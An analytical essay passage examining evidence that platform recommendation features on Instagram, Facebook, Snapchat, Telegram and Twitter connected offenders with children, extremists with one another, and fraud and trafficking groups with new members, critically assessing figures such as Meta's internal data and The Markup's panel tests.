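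The objection is fair for some of the evidence, such as the 80% figure, which would be much more informative with the analysis behind it. It is weaker for the comparison between 27% and 7%, because the figure for all adults already provides context. Meta's statement on the FTC evidence, as Bloomberg Law quotes it, doesn't dispute either percentage.

Meta also says it began work in 2018 to restrict recommendations for potentially suspicious adults. In an earlier version of the Bloomberg story, Griffin and Wagner (2025) quote a fuller statement about technology that Meta launched in 2021. The technology identifies adults who have shown suspicious behaviour, such as those a teenager has blocked, and prevents them from finding, following or interacting with teenagers. Meta said, "We don't recommend these accounts to teens, or vice versa."

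The 2019 figures show that the work begun in 2018 had not solved the problem after about a year. The 2022 audit is harder to interpret, because Meta may have excluded the adults it considered suspicious while the audit used a broader definition and counted others. Even if so, Instagram was suggesting to teenagers, in one day, 1.4 million accounts that Meta had some reason to think might break its rules on contact with children.

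On Facebook the delay seems to have been longer. The school districts quote an internal document, "we were recommending minors to potentially suspicious adults and vice versa", about People You May Know, and they date this to at least the end of 2023. According to Norring's packet, a 2024 document shows that Meta started to deal with the problem only in the second half of 2023, about three years after the chat in which the feature was blamed for 80% of violating connections.

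Levine also told the jury about a 2023 email in which Kevin Martin, Meta's head of global policy, listed the company's limits on contact between adults and children. According to Levine's account in Hughes, Martin then wrote that Meta had never enforced them. The limits covered who could talk to whom, so the email doesn't directly show what happened to suggestions, but it is a reason to be cautious about treating a policy as proof that the protection worked.

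### The 2023 investigation of Instagram

Outsiders had found a related problem before most of these records became public. In June 2023, *Instagram Connects Vast Pedophile Network* (Horwitz and Blunt, 2023) described an investigation by The Wall Street Journal, the Stanford Internet Observatory and the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The investigation found large numbers of Instagram accounts that openly advertised sexual material of children, and others that followed or bought from them.

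The Stanford researchers started from hashtags the sellers used and found 405 accounts offering "self-generated" material. The account holders claimed to be children, some as young as 12. Using network-mapping software, the researchers found that 112 of the accounts had 22,000 unique followers combined. At the University of Massachusetts, Levine's Rescue Lab studied how offenders on Instagram fit into child exploitation elsewhere online. Levine later testified for New Mexico, so his testimony and the 2023 investigation are not fully independent.

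Some of the 22,000 followers may have been other sellers, automated accounts or people who were just curious, rather than buyers. But the number leaves out the followers of the other 293 sellers and everyone who looked without following. Current and former Meta employees who had worked on child safety gave the Journal an estimate in the high hundreds of thousands, if not millions, for accounts that existed mainly to follow sexualised content about children. That category is also broader than people who buy illegal material.

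The researchers viewed a single account in the network from new test accounts. Instagram immediately suggested apparent buyers and sellers, and accounts that linked to trading sites elsewhere. Following a handful of these suggestions was enough to flood a test account with sexualised content about children. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Addressing the distribution of illicit sexual content by minors online* concludes that the recommendation algorithms "effectively advertise" the material.

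New test accounts like these usually overstate what established users would see, but one case in the investigation involved an established account. Sarah Adams, a Canadian mother, had built an audience on Instagram by discussing child exploitation. One of her followers sent her an account promoting incest with small children, and she opened it for a few seconds to report it. Over the next few days, horrified parents told her that Instagram was recommending that account to them when they looked at her profile.

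Horwitz and Blunt attribute this to Adams's brief contact with the account. Another possible explanation is that several of her followers may also have visited it, perhaps to report it, and a system that learns from behaviour then treated the two accounts as similar because they had visitors in common. In either case, Instagram treated an alarmed person's visit as a sign of interest and suggested the account to parents who wanted nothing to do with it. A Meta spokesman said that the account broke the rules and that Instagram had made a mistake in enforcing them.

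Suggestions also undermined Meta's attempts to remove the network. After the company took down many of the accounts that the researchers and the Journal reported, Levine looked at some of the remaining sellers and found that viewing even one led Instagram to recommend new ones. A buyer who had lost contact with one seller could therefore find another without searching. Removing accounts from such a network one at a time will have less effect while the platform keeps recommending the rest.

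The Stanford team found 128 seller accounts on Twitter, less than a third of the number on Instagram. Twitter had far fewer users, so sellers may not have been proportionally rarer there. But Twitter recommended such accounts less and removed them much faster. David Thiel, the Observatory's chief technologist and a former Meta employee, blamed Instagram's content-discovery features, including recommendations and search. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of suggestions, since the two platforms also differed in their hashtags, their speed of removal and the age of their users.

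Meta acknowledged problems with its enforcement and set up an internal task force. It said it had taken down 27 paedophile networks in two years and removed 490,000 accounts for breaking its child safety rules in January 2023. It also blocked thousands of hashtags and found that a software fault had kept it from processing a substantial share of user reports. It said it was working to stop its systems from recommending potentially paedophilic adults to one another.

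Instagram added that users saw child exploitation in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the posts they viewed. This average doesn't show whether those views were concentrated in a small network of users. Suppose 1,000 users each view 100 posts a day, or 100,000 in total. If one user sees ten exploitative posts a day and the others see none, the rate is exactly 1 in 10,000.

### Buyers, sellers and children who want no contact

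The investigation and Meta's internal figures describe different problems. In the network that Horwitz and Blunt reported on, buyers and sellers were looking for each other, and both had reason to accept a suggestion. In Meta's figures on groomers, the adult wanted the connection and the child usually did not know why. We therefore can't use the 405 sellers to estimate how common grooming is, or the 2 million minors to estimate how many people trade in illegal material.

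If a seller's account really belonged to a 14-year-old, she was a victim of the people who bought from her. The Stanford Internet Observatory notes that some children produce such material because someone is coercing them. Adults posing as children may also run some of these accounts.

Offenders also use the platform to meet each other. According to Ortutay, a Meta presentation from March 2021 described sexualised comments on children's posts as a way for bad actors to "identify and connect with one another". Two men who leave such comments on the same child's photo have shown a common interest, which an embedding can record. If Instagram then suggests one to the other, neither is likely to complain.

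Different kinds of harmful connection need different rules about who can be suggested to whom. A rule against suggesting suspicious adults and minors to each other would protect children from unwanted contact. It would also separate some buyers from sellers, but only where the platform knew that the seller was a minor. To avoid connecting offenders with each other, a platform would also have to stop suggesting suspicious adults to one another. Meta said in 2023 that it was still working on this.

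### Sextortion and drug dealing on Snapchat

Unwanted contact can lead to sextortion, in which an offender demands money from a child, typically by threatening to publish nude images of the child. A special agent told the New Mexico court that his division received dozens of reports a month about sextortion of New Mexico victims on Instagram. The head of an arts school in Santa Fe testified that his son was sextorted on Instagram at 15, and that it caused "a lot of rupture in the family".

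The court also found that Snapchat is the main platform criminals use for sextortion. This finding came from a state representative's answers, which helped Meta show that other companies shared responsibility. The statement is more credible because the state had no obvious reason to exaggerate Snapchat's role in a case against Meta. But the finding includes no numbers and no explanation of how offenders and victims first connected.

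Snapchat's friend suggestions, Quick Add, could help offenders in much the same way as People You May Know. Suppose a school has 400 pupils, each friends with 100 of the others, and a stranger persuades three pupils to accept a friend request. If friendships were spread evenly, about 230 of the remaining 397 would share at least one friend with him. The number would be lower if the three belonged to the same circle, but he would then share more friends with each person in it.

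Shared friends can make the offender look familiar to the next child. They can also make his threat more frightening, because a victim who sees that he is connected to her classmates has more reason to believe he could send them her pictures.

Drug dealers can benefit from the same links without deceiving or threatening anyone. A dealer with several customers at one school shares friends with many of their classmates, some of whom may want to buy. Snapchat has trained its suggestion model on recent interactions, so a dealer who exchanges messages with dozens of local teenagers every day would also have many links in that data.

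Devin Norring died in 2020 after taking a single counterfeit pill containing fentanyl. He had migraines and dental pain, and important medical appointments were cancelled because of the pandemic. His mother told the Senate that Snapchat connected him with a local dealer, who went on selling to children on the platform long after his death. She doesn't name Quick Add or say how the two first made contact, so Quick Add may have suggested one to the other, or Devin may have found the dealer through a friend or a search. He was 19, so a rule that protected only minors from such suggestions would not have covered him.

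Norring and other bereaved families met Snapchat executives in the spring of 2021. By her account, the executives said that parents should have monitored their children better and that the families could not sue because of Section 230, a US law that protects platforms from many claims over what their users post. Two years later, Snapchat declined to comment on the investigation by the Journal and its academic partners. Stanford's researchers thought Snapchat did little to create networks of buyers and sellers, because people used it mainly for direct messages.

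That assessment was about networks trading in sexual material, and a sextortionist or dealer needs direct messages once he has found someone. Norring described an answer about blame and legal liability, which leaves open whether Quick Add introduced dealers to their customers. Snap, which owns Snapchat, could check by comparing the accounts it has removed for drug dealing or sextortion with its records of the suggestions that led to their friendships.

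## Group recommendations and extremist movements

A groomer or a drug dealer needs one connection at a time, but a political movement has to bring many people together. A group does this by having each member accept a single suggestion to join. Facebook also suggests friends from among the members of a user's groups, so joining a group of 10,000 people may add thousands of potential friend suggestions.

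Unlike a network of friends of friends, a group also has administrators, who can approve posts, announce a protest to every member at once, or tell members where to go if the platform closes the group.

### How platforms choose groups to suggest

A platform can suggest groups based on which groups a user's friends have joined and which topics the user has recently engaged with. It can also compare groups by their members. Suppose a platform with 10 million users is choosing another group to suggest to the 2,000 members of a militia group, an armed private organisation. The table compares two candidates.

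| Candidate | Members | Members it shares with the militia group | Share of the militia group's members who belong | Share of all users who belong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National football group | 2,000,000 | 600 | 30% | 20% |
| Second militia group | 5,000 | 400 | 20% | 0.05% |

A system that ranks groups only by the share of militia members who belong to them suggests the football group first. But football is popular among users generally, and militia members are only 1.5 times as likely as the average user to be in that group. They are 400 times as likely to be in the second militia group, so a system that corrects for group size ranks it far above the football group. The system needs no information about what any of the groups discuss.

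### The 64% figure

The best-known number about group suggestions comes from a 2016 internal Facebook presentation, quoted in *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020): "64% of all extremist group joins are due to our recommendation tools". Most of this activity came from two features, "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover". The presentation's conclusion was, "Our recommendation systems grow the problem."

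The presentation, credited to Monica Lee, a sociologist at Facebook, described large political groups in Germany. Extremist content was thriving in more than a third of them. Most of these groups were private or secret, and a small number of hyperactive users had a disproportionate influence on them.

It is unclear whether the 64% figure covers only Germany. "All" could mean every extremist group on Facebook or only those the researchers had found in Germany. Other employees told Horwitz and Seetharaman that the problem was not unique to Germany, but the percentage may have differed elsewhere. It is safer to read the figure as describing German political groups in 2016. Kornbluh (2021), in testimony published by the German Marshall Fund, cites it without mentioning Germany and calls Facebook's algorithms "responsible" for the joins.

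The published account doesn't define "extremist". It describes the content as racist, conspiracy-minded and pro-Russian, a description that could cover both a neo-Nazi group and one that mostly shares articles from Russian state media. Facebook declined to say how it had dealt with the problem.

The figure also does not show how many joins the suggestions caused, because some of the people who accepted one would have found the group anyway. A comparison with ordinary groups would have helped. On LinkedIn, recommendations accounted for more than half of all group joins by 2012. If Facebook's figure for gardening groups was also around 64%, its tools were not favouring extremist groups, although they were still bringing those groups members.

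Two years after the presentation, Facebook changed its algorithm to boost group recommendations, according to The Markup. Critics warned at the time that polarising content would flourish. Around then, an internal team called Common Ground considered suggesting a wider range of groups than people ordinarily came across. The team acknowledged that some of its proposals were "antigrowth", and Facebook later disbanded it.

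Guy Rosen responded for Facebook the day after the article appeared, in *Investments to Fight Polarization* (Rosen, 2020). He accused the newspaper of wilfully ignoring the company's efforts but did not mention the 64% figure. He wrote that Facebook had restricted which groups it recommended, and that it stopped recommending groups if they repeatedly shared content that broke its rules or that fact-checkers had rated false.

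Rosen's restrictions may well have reduced the number, but he gave no newer figure to show it. The restrictions applied only to groups with a record of violations, so they could not stop Facebook from recommending a new group in its first days. They would also miss a group that spread hostility without breaking a specific rule.

### Carol's Journey to QAnon

In 2019 a Facebook researcher tested what the company would suggest to a new conservative user. The whistleblower Frances Haugen disclosed the resulting report, *Carol's Journey to QAnon*. QAnon is a conspiracy theory that Donald Trump is fighting a secret war against Satan-worshipping paedophiles in government, business and the media.

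According to VICE's *Facebook Knew It Was Fueling QAnon*, the researcher began the test by following a few verified or high-quality conservative pages, including those of Fox News, Donald Trump and Melania Trump. The suggested pages became polarising within one day and included conspiracy content within two days. A QAnon recommendation came in less than a week.

CBS News' *Facebook internal documents show execs knew platform spread misinformation* adds that the researcher then engaged with the content Facebook suggested. Each of Carol's clicks was a signal to recommend more of the same. A real user who followed Fox News might have ignored the first odd suggestion and received fewer like it. The test therefore shows how quickly the system could lead a very willing user to QAnon, but not how many conservative users it led there.

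The reports also don't make clear how much of the result involved groups. VICE's quotation about the first day refers to pages, which broadcast to their followers. The later QAnon recommendation could have been for either a page or a group. VICE describes several test accounts, while CBS News describes only one.

Many QAnon supporters presumably followed Trump's page too, so a system that compared audiences would have found a strong connection between QAnon and the page. This could plausibly explain the recommendations without any preference for conspiracy theories in Facebook's code. Nieman Lab's *QAnon Facebook groups are growing at a rapid pace around the world* quotes a 2020 count by The Guardian of more than 170 QAnon groups, pages and accounts on Facebook and Instagram, with 4.5 million followers in total. That total counts people who followed several of them more than once, and a system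 that compares audiences uses these overlaps to find connections.

Facebook was slow to act on what it had learned. An employee who left in 2020 wrote that the company had known "for over a year" that its recommendations could quickly lead users to conspiracy theories and groups. According to VICE, the employee praised the team cleaning up the recommendations in the same note, but complained that Facebook had hesitated to filter out groups like QAnon until the week before.

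### Stop the Steal and the people who sent the invitations

After the US presidential election of November 2020, groups using the slogan "Stop the Steal" spread the false claim that Trump had won. The first appeared on Facebook on election night. Amy Kremer, one of its administrators, also helped organise the rally that preceded the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Facebook closed the group because of hate and incitement to violence in the comments, but others quickly replaced it. At their peak, almost all of the fastest-growing groups on Facebook were Stop the Steal groups.

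An internal task force later studied how this had happened, and BuzzFeed News published its report in full. Invitations led to 67% of joins. About 30% of invitations came from 0.3% of inviters, "super-inviters" who had each invited more than 500 people. The largest group had 137 super-inviters, 88 of whom administered other Stop the Steal groups.

Many super-inviters had probably been adding strangers as friends. Of the 137, 73% had seen more than half of their own friend requests rejected, and 125 seemed to be hiding where they lived. Friend suggestions would have given them an easy way to find people to approach, but the task force did not report where they had found their friends.

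About a third of joins happened without an invitation, and 82% of people who sent invitations invited fewer than ten others. The task force thought that a small number of organisers had boosted a movement that also had real popular support.

Recommendations appear to have played a much smaller part here than in the German groups. If two thirds of joins came from invitations, recommendations can have led directly to at most a third, and some of those people must have used search or a link. But Facebook had promised in October 2020 to stop recommending political groups in the United States, so invitations may have dominated partly because Facebook was suggesting these groups less than it otherwise would have.

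Some invitations may also have begun as suggestions. According to Kornbluh, Facebook used data about users' activities to recommend people for group members to invite. If a member invited someone from that list and that person joined, the join would count as the result of an invitation, even though Facebook had suggested the person.

Kornbluh also reported that Facebook directed people who liked certain militia pages towards other militia groups. The internal task force found that many members of Stop the Steal groups also belonged to militia groups or to groups of the Proud Boys, a far-right organisation that Facebook had banned. With that much overlap, any system that recommends groups based on shared membership would tend to suggest militia groups to people who had joined Stop the Steal groups only to protest about the election, unless the platform had already removed the militia groups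 or barred them from recommendations.

The task force's main criticism was that Facebook had examined each group separately. Moderators could close a group once it had enough violations, but many posts broke no rule on their own, and moderators didn't see the connections between groups until after the attack on the Capitol. A recommendation filter that scores groups one at a time misses the same connections. Shared administrators and super-inviters would have linked a new group to those Facebook had already closed.

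Facebook tried this kind of approach in early 2021. When it closed Stop the Steal groups, it temporarily restricted other groups that many of their members then joined. The Patriot Party, a rival movement trying to recruit these members, never grew as large. The task force attributed much of this to its restrictions, but the new movement also had less famous leaders. Only 1.1% of the members of the Stop the Steal groups that Facebook acted against had joined one of the Patriot Party groups it acted against.

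### Limits on invitations

Facebook had already seen mass invitations in 2020, when groups opposing quarantine rules grew quickly. It responded by limiting each person to 100 invitations a day. As Stop the Steal grew, it added a temporary limit of 30 invitations an hour for some new groups when users were inviting people they had befriended less than three days earlier.

The limit of 100 invitations a day was strict enough to restrain the most extreme inviters. VICE reports that one QAnon supporter sent over 377,000 group invitations in less than five months, or about 2,500 a day. Under the limit, that person could have sent only about 15,000. But a Stop the Steal super-inviter could still invite 500 people in five days, and 137 people could send a total of 13,700 invitations a day. The task force concluded that the limits worked only to a certain extent.

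Facebook then withdrew the daily limit because of a "significant regression on Group growth", according to an internal report quoted by VICE. This suggests that the limit reduced joins. It is unclear from the quotation how many of the lost joins were to harmful groups, so Facebook may have been protecting both its own growth and that of harmless groups such as football clubs and parents' groups.

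### Promises to stop recommending political groups

In October 2020 Mark Zuckerberg told a Senate hearing that Facebook would stop recommending political groups, according to *Senator Markey Statement on Facebook Announcement* (2021). On 11 January 2021, days after the attack on the Capitol, the company repeated that it was "not recommending civic groups for people to join".

The Markup paid a panel of Facebook users across the country to share data from their feeds, which allowed it to check whether Facebook had stopped recommending partisan political groups, as it had said it would. In December 2020, 12 of the 100 groups that Facebook recommended most often to the more than 1,900 panellists were political, according to The Markup's *Facebook Said It Would Stop Pushing Users to Join Partisan Political Groups* (2021). In some of these groups, users advocated violence and storming the Capitol.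 More than 19% of the panellists who had voted for Trump received a suggestion for a group supporting the commentator Candace Owens for president in 2024. Biden voters were less likely to see political groups recommended.

Facebook began investigating on the day the article appeared. According to The Markup's *Leaked Facebook Documents Reveal How Company Failed on Election Promise* (2021), engineers found that Facebook updated its list of political groups in real time, but some servers and phones kept old recommendations for 24 to 48 hours. A group could therefore keep appearing after Facebook had put it on the list, and one growing as fast as Stop the Steal could grow considerably in that time.

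A larger problem was that the company's filter for identifying political groups considered only what members had posted or viewed in the previous seven days. Even a group with an openly political name could come off the list after a week of discussing other topics, and Facebook could then recommend it again. This turnover accounted for almost 90% of the times users saw a political group recommended during the period Facebook examined.

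By 25 January an employee had declared the problem "mitigated". Two days later, Zuckerberg said Facebook would keep political groups out of its recommendations for the long term and extend the US policy worldwide, according to The Vibes' *Facebook to stop recommending political groups to users* (2021). Rosen later said the company had cancelled plans to resume recommending civic or health groups, according to a Wall Street Journal article later included in the record of a 2023 congressional hearing.

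Political groups briefly almost disappeared from the recommendations, both in The Markup's data and in Facebook's. But between February and June 2021, just under a third of 2,315 panellists received at least one suggestion to join a political group. Some of these groups again had members who explicitly advocated violence. Others had names like Michigan Republicans and Bernie Sanders for President, 2020, so a filter could have recognised them as political from their names alone.

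Both tests show that Facebook was not keeping its promise, but they can't show whether the problem was growing or shrinking because they measured different things. The earlier test counted the political groups among the most common suggestions, while the later one counted the people who were shown any political group over about four months. A single suggestion was enough for a panellist to be counted in the later test, so "a third" may represent a small share of everything Facebook suggested.

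Facebook had similar trouble with health groups. In May 2021 a spokesperson said the company had a policy against recommending them, but it had suggested to one panellist a group that described Covid-19 as a hoax, according to The Markup's *Facebook Said It Would Stop Recommending Anti-Vaccine Groups. It Didn't* (2021). A ban on recommending any health groups would also hide patients' groups that can be very useful to people with rare illnesses. If the filter fails, patients may lose those suggestions while others still see the conspiracy groups.

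Little is publicly known about how these restrictions affected membership. Stop the Steal grew rapidly while the first one was supposed to be in force, which shows that a movement can grow without much help from recommendations. Recommendations may still make a difference, because the movement might have grown faster with them, and some of its groups may have been recommended anyway.

It is also unclear whether Facebook still keeps political groups out of its recommendations in 2026. The latest public test appears to be The Markup's, from the first half of 2021. Facebook had broken its promise twice by then, so its description of the policy as permanent is weak evidence of what it does five years later.

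### Telegram's similar channels

Telegram, a messaging app, once had no such recommendations. Its founder, Pavel Durov, said in 2023 that users received only content they had subscribed to. That November, the app introduced "similar channels", a list of up to 100 suggestions that now appears with most channels. A channel usually lets its owner broadcast to subscribers, so joining one doesn't connect subscribers to each other as directly as joining a Facebook group would. But many extremist channels also direct subscribers to chats or local meetings.

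The most detailed study is the Southern Poverty Law Center's *Telegram's Toxic Recommendations Perpetuate Extremism* (2024). The Center, a US civil rights organisation, started with a new account and 300 English-language extremist channels. It collected the similar channels Telegram recommended for each, then did the same for the channels it found, for three rounds in total. This produced a map of 28,049 channels with 221,250 recommendations between them.

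The neo-Nazi channel Zoomerwaffen received the most recommendations, 564. Some came from less openly violent channels about world politics. Telegram also suggested different kinds of extremism to the same audience. Visitors to Disclose.TV, which promotes conspiracy theories, received suggestions for a white nationalist channel and for one aimed at misogynist "incels".

Telegram also suggested extremist channels in less likely places. It recommended a channel linked to a white nationalist movement to visitors to the channel of the Roman Catholic Archdiocese of Singapore. The Center found such examples by starting from extremist channels and following their connections outwards, so its findings don't show how often an ordinary user would see one. Estimating that would require a random sample of channels and the share of their suggestions that led to extremist ones.

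The BBC's *Telegram pushes extremist groups to users* reports Telegram's claim that the feature shows only channels on the same topic as those a user already follows. This doesn't fit the company's own explanation that it chooses channels based on "similarities in their subscriber bases", or a demonstration by Megan Squire, the study's lead researcher. When she searched for "Donald Trump" from a new account, Telegram immediately suggested several QAnon channels.

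Recommendations based on shared subscribers can have little to do with a channel's topic. Of the 93 channels that Telegram recommended to visitors of Tucker Carlson's official channel, 67 were in Russian. Carlson had interviewed Vladimir Putin and Durov within the previous year, which may have brought him many Russian subscribers. The method can also reward people who run several channels. A dozen channels involved in scams shared tens of thousands of users, so Telegram recommended each of them to the others' visitors.

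Studies of channels in other languages have found similar patterns. Peeters and Willaert (2026), in *'Dark metrics' and the mainstreaming of political extremism on Dutch-speaking Telegram*, started from the channels of two far-right parties, one Dutch and one Belgian. Both parties compete in elections, but the surrounding channels were mostly far-right or conspiratorial, and some repeated a pro-Russian account of current events.

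*Fragmented Flows* (2025), an Italian study, looked at whether these suggestions merely repeat connections that channels make themselves. It examined 190,970 messages from 531 fringe channels and compared the similar-channel network with the network of forwarded messages. Only 12% of the channels that appeared in either network appeared in both. The communities found in the two networks also matched weakly, scoring 0.20 on a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 is the match expected by chance.

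This suggests that the similar channels feature can show users communities they would not discover from forwarded messages alone. But the study didn't measure how many people joined. The suggested channels also shared subscribers already, so at least some people had found both without the feature.

Telegram can exclude a channel from its recommendations. Near the end of the Southern Poverty Law Center's study, Zoomerwaffen disappeared from the recommendations on channels where it had previously appeared. Telegram did not explain why, or why it had left other channels in place.

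### Suggested accounts on Twitter

*Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms* (2024) reports a more favourable result for Twitter's "Who to Follow". Duskin, Schafer and colleagues created 20 accounts during the 2022 US midterm elections, each of which began by following one Democratic or Republican Senate candidate. For three to eight weeks, half the accounts followed those that Twitter suggested, usually four to six of them twice a day, while the other half followed accounts that their existing contacts had retweeted.

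Twitter's suggestions led to denser networks, with more accounts following each other, as expected from methods based on shared connections. But these networks were less politically uniform than those built from retweets, and they offered fewer opportunities to see false or misleading claims about the election. People who retweet each other may agree more than people who have followers in common.

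The result is good evidence that an algorithm is not always worse than people's own choices. It is less informative about extremist movements, because every account started with a mainstream candidate and never liked or posted anything. An account that started with a militia leader might have produced quite different results. Following retweeted accounts at random also only roughly imitates how people choose whom to follow.

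In *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025) later used 18 of the accounts to examine what Twitter then showed them. They found that the political slant of the timelines depended more on the politics of the accounts each one followed than on Twitter's ranking of posts. This makes follow suggestions more important, since they help determine which accounts a user follows.

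Twitter has since become X and changed considerably. More recent tests have mainly examined which posts X shows. For example, *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) summarises a test that used 120 automated accounts during the 2024 US presidential election. In that test, right-leaning accounts benefited most when X showed posts to people who didn't follow the author. No comparable test of suggested accounts on TikTok seems to be available.

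### People who were already looking

Perhaps most people who accept a suggestion to join an extremist group already wanted something like it, and the suggestion saves them a search without changing their beliefs. *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) explains why this is difficult to disprove. People drawn to fringe content surround themselves with others like them, so finding them together doesn't show that the platform brought them together.

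A study of 231 million adult US Facebook accounts and 200 million Instagram accounts measured exposure to pages, groups, accounts and websites that fact-checkers had repeatedly caught spreading falsehoods. Only 1.1% of the content the median Facebook user saw came from these sources. That fits the idea that few people end up in harmful communities by accident, though a median doesn't show what the most exposed users see. The measure also leaves out extremist groups that don't share falsehoods.

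The large role of invitations in Stop the Steal also supports this view. Its supporters had heard Trump himself claim that the election was stolen, and many would have looked for a group even without Facebook's suggestions.

People interested in one topic aren't necessarily looking for whatever the system connects with it. Carol began with Fox News, not QAnon, and Telegram's suggestions led from conspiracy theories to white nationalism. Someone who joins a group to complain about an election may never have thought of joining a militia. Facebook also suggested ISIS supporters to a researcher who had only liked news pages about the Philippines.

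Even people looking for an extremist group may not find one, or may lose interest before they do. A man who sympathises with a militia but knows nobody in it can't train with its members or help to plan an attack. A suggestion that connects him with them can make him more dangerous without changing his opinions. The argument that recommendations serve existing demand is therefore a better defence against the charge of radicalising people than of helping them organise.

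Facebook's mistakes may have created a way to measure how many joins its recommendations add. When it added a group to the political list, some phones and servers kept recommending the group for up to two days while others had already stopped. If chance mostly determined which users still had the old recommendations, the company could compare how many users with and without them joined the group, including through search or an invitation. The difference would show how many joins the recommendations had added. Such a short period would miss slower effects, but this comparison would give a better answer than the 64%.

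## Fraud groups and other illegal trade

Someone selling stolen card details usually needs customers who are strangers, whereas an extremist can invite friends to join a group. In Mongabay's *Facebook is a hub for illegal wildlife trade* (2026), the researcher Russell Gray describes how a poacher might sell a captured pangolin, a scaly mammal trafficked for its meat and scales. People nearby can't afford it or know the sale is illegal, so the poacher goes to a Facebook group for pangolin sales. The buyer there is the poacher's first contact with a wider network of traffickers. Illegal markets also depend on people in different roles, such as couriers and escrow services, which hold the buyer's money until the goods arrive. Both advertise in these groups.

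*Wildlife has a Facebook problem* (Gray and Haysom, 2026) reports that sellers typically post the same advert in many similar groups. They usually have to join a group before they can post in it, so the groups end up sharing members. A system that compares groups by their members will then suggest the others to a newcomer who has joined only one. The newcomer can use them to compare prices, reach more customers or keep trading if the first group closes.

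### Stolen cards and criminal services

In April 2019, *Hiding in plain sight*, by Munshaw and Schultz, described 74 Facebook groups that their security research team, Cisco Talos, had found. Members offered stolen bank and card details, logins for other people's accounts, and tools for sending spam. The groups had about 385,000 members in total, though people who belonged to several groups were probably counted more than once. Many had obvious names, such as "Spam Professional", and some had existed for up to eight years.

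The researchers found the groups by searching for words like "carding" and "CVV", the security code on a bank card. They wrote that once someone had joined one or more of the groups, Facebook's algorithms "will often suggest similar groups", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Sure Is Easy to Find a Cybercriminal Group to Join on Facebook*. The quotation includes no figure for how often. SecureWorld (2019) went further and wrote that Facebook helped criminals reconnect after it had closed their groups. But the Talos passage it quotes makes only the more general point that the algorithms can't distinguish harmless from illegal activity.

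There is better evidence that deleted groups came back. A year earlier, the journalist Brian Krebs had spent two hours searching and found more than 100 similar groups with about 300,000 members. Facebook deleted most of the groups he reported, but many soon reappeared under similar names with the same members, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2019). Suggestions may have helped those members find the new groups, but an administrator could also have messaged them.

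Krebs reported the new groups through Facebook's ordinary reporting tool, and Facebook replied that they broke no rules. When Talos used the same tool, Facebook removed some groups but only individual posts from others. Facebook took down most of the rest after the Talos researchers contacted its security team, but new groups continued to appear.

### Fake reviews

In fake-review groups, sellers offer shoppers a refund or payment for praising a product on Amazon or another site. In June 2019 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) told Facebook to remove such content and stop it from returning. The CMA had identified 26 groups, and Facebook said it had removed most of them.

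The consumer organisation Which? then looked at ten other groups. Their combined membership rose from 85,647 to 105,669 in 30 days (Walsh, 2019, *Facebook still flooded with fake review groups, warns Which?*), an increase of 23%. Walsh gives nearly 19%, apparently because she divided the increase by the final total instead of the initial one.

Walsh suspected that people from the groups that had closed had moved to these groups. Facebook regularly suggested similar groups to the account that Which? used, but some administrators also listed other groups to join in case theirs closed. The membership figures don't show how many people came by each route, and some of the new members may never have belonged to a group that closed. Facebook removed nine of the ten groups after Which? reported them.

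Sellers kept trading fake reviews on Facebook after it promised the CMA in January 2020 that it would improve detection. That August, Which?'s *Facebook failing to stop the trading of fake reviews* (2020) described sellers writing "revie-ws" and "r*fund" to avoid Facebook's filters. By April 2021 Facebook had removed 16,000 groups that traded fake reviews, according to Which?'s *Facebook to suspend users promoting fake reviews* (2021). It had also agreed to suspend or ban people who repeatedly created such groups and to make the groups harder to find through search, according to The Canary.

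In January 2022 Which? still found 18 fake review groups with more than 200,000 members, some dating from 2011 and 2014, according to Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Which? blasts Facebook and Twitter over fake review factories*. Amazon sued more than 10,000 group administrators that year. In 2023 Which? found over a dozen groups, according to its *Facebook still infiltrated by fake review factories*. One was only weeks old and had gained 503 members in a week.

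Walsh found much more improvement on eBay. The CMA had identified 100 eBay listings that sold fake reviews, and she found only one in her follow-up. Part of the reason may be that a seller who loses a listing has to attract new buyers, while the members of a closed group can move together.

### Antiquities and wildlife

The ATHAR Project, a group of anthropologists who track antiquities trafficking, studied 95 Arabic-language Facebook groups in which looters and dealers sold artefacts. The groups had 1,947,195 members in total, according to the project's report *Facebook's Black Market in Antiquities*, first published in June 2019. Some sellers offered mosaics and coffins that were still in the ground, so they could find a buyer before digging them up.

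Katie Paul, the project's co-director, came across the groups by chance while searching for Arabic terms for antiquities. After that, "each time I would join one group it would recommend three more", she said in Quartz's *Terrorists are trafficking antiquities with impunity on Facebook*. Her account clearly describes how suggestions can lead from one trading group to the next, but it is one researcher's recollection, and few ordinary users would join group after group as she did.

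Researchers studying wildlife sales have counted groups and Pages on Facebook. Paul wrote *Two Clicks Away* (2020) for the Alliance to Counter Crime Online, a network of campaigners and researchers. The team searched Facebook in four languages for phrases such as "ivory for sale" and recorded 281 groups and 473 Pages. The campaign organisation Avaaz examined group suggestions more directly in *Towards extinction* (2022). Gray and Haysom analysed adverts that monitors had collected in ten countries between April 2024 and March 2026.

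| Study | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Paul, 2020 | Wildlife-sale Pages found through Facebook's "Related Pages" | 137 of 473 (29%) |
| Avaaz, 2022 | Wildlife-themed suggestions that led to a group with animal-sale posts | 72 of 95 (76%) |
| Avaaz, 2022 | Wildlife-themed suggestions that led to possible trafficking in protected species | 51 of 95 (54%) |
| Gray and Haysom, 2026 | Facebook adverts seen without searching for them | 12,782 of 16,290 (78%) |
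| Gray and Haysom, 2026 | Facebook adverts recorded as explicitly recommended or sponsored | 114 of 16,290 (0.7%) |

The 29% describes how researchers found Pages, so it depends on how they divided their time between searching and following suggestions. It doesn't apply to the groups, which they found with basic searches. In later testimony to Congress, Peters (2021) said that Facebook had recommended 29% of the "pages and groups". With the groups included, the share would be 18%.

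The study does show that suggestions can reveal sellers whom a search might miss. Only 40 of the 137 suggested Pages (29%) had "sale", "buy" or "sell" in their names, compared with 231 of the other 336 (69%). In one case, a search led to an Arabic-language Page with about 5,000 likes. Facebook's suggestions then led from that Page through two others to a pet shop in Amman with about 16,000 likes.

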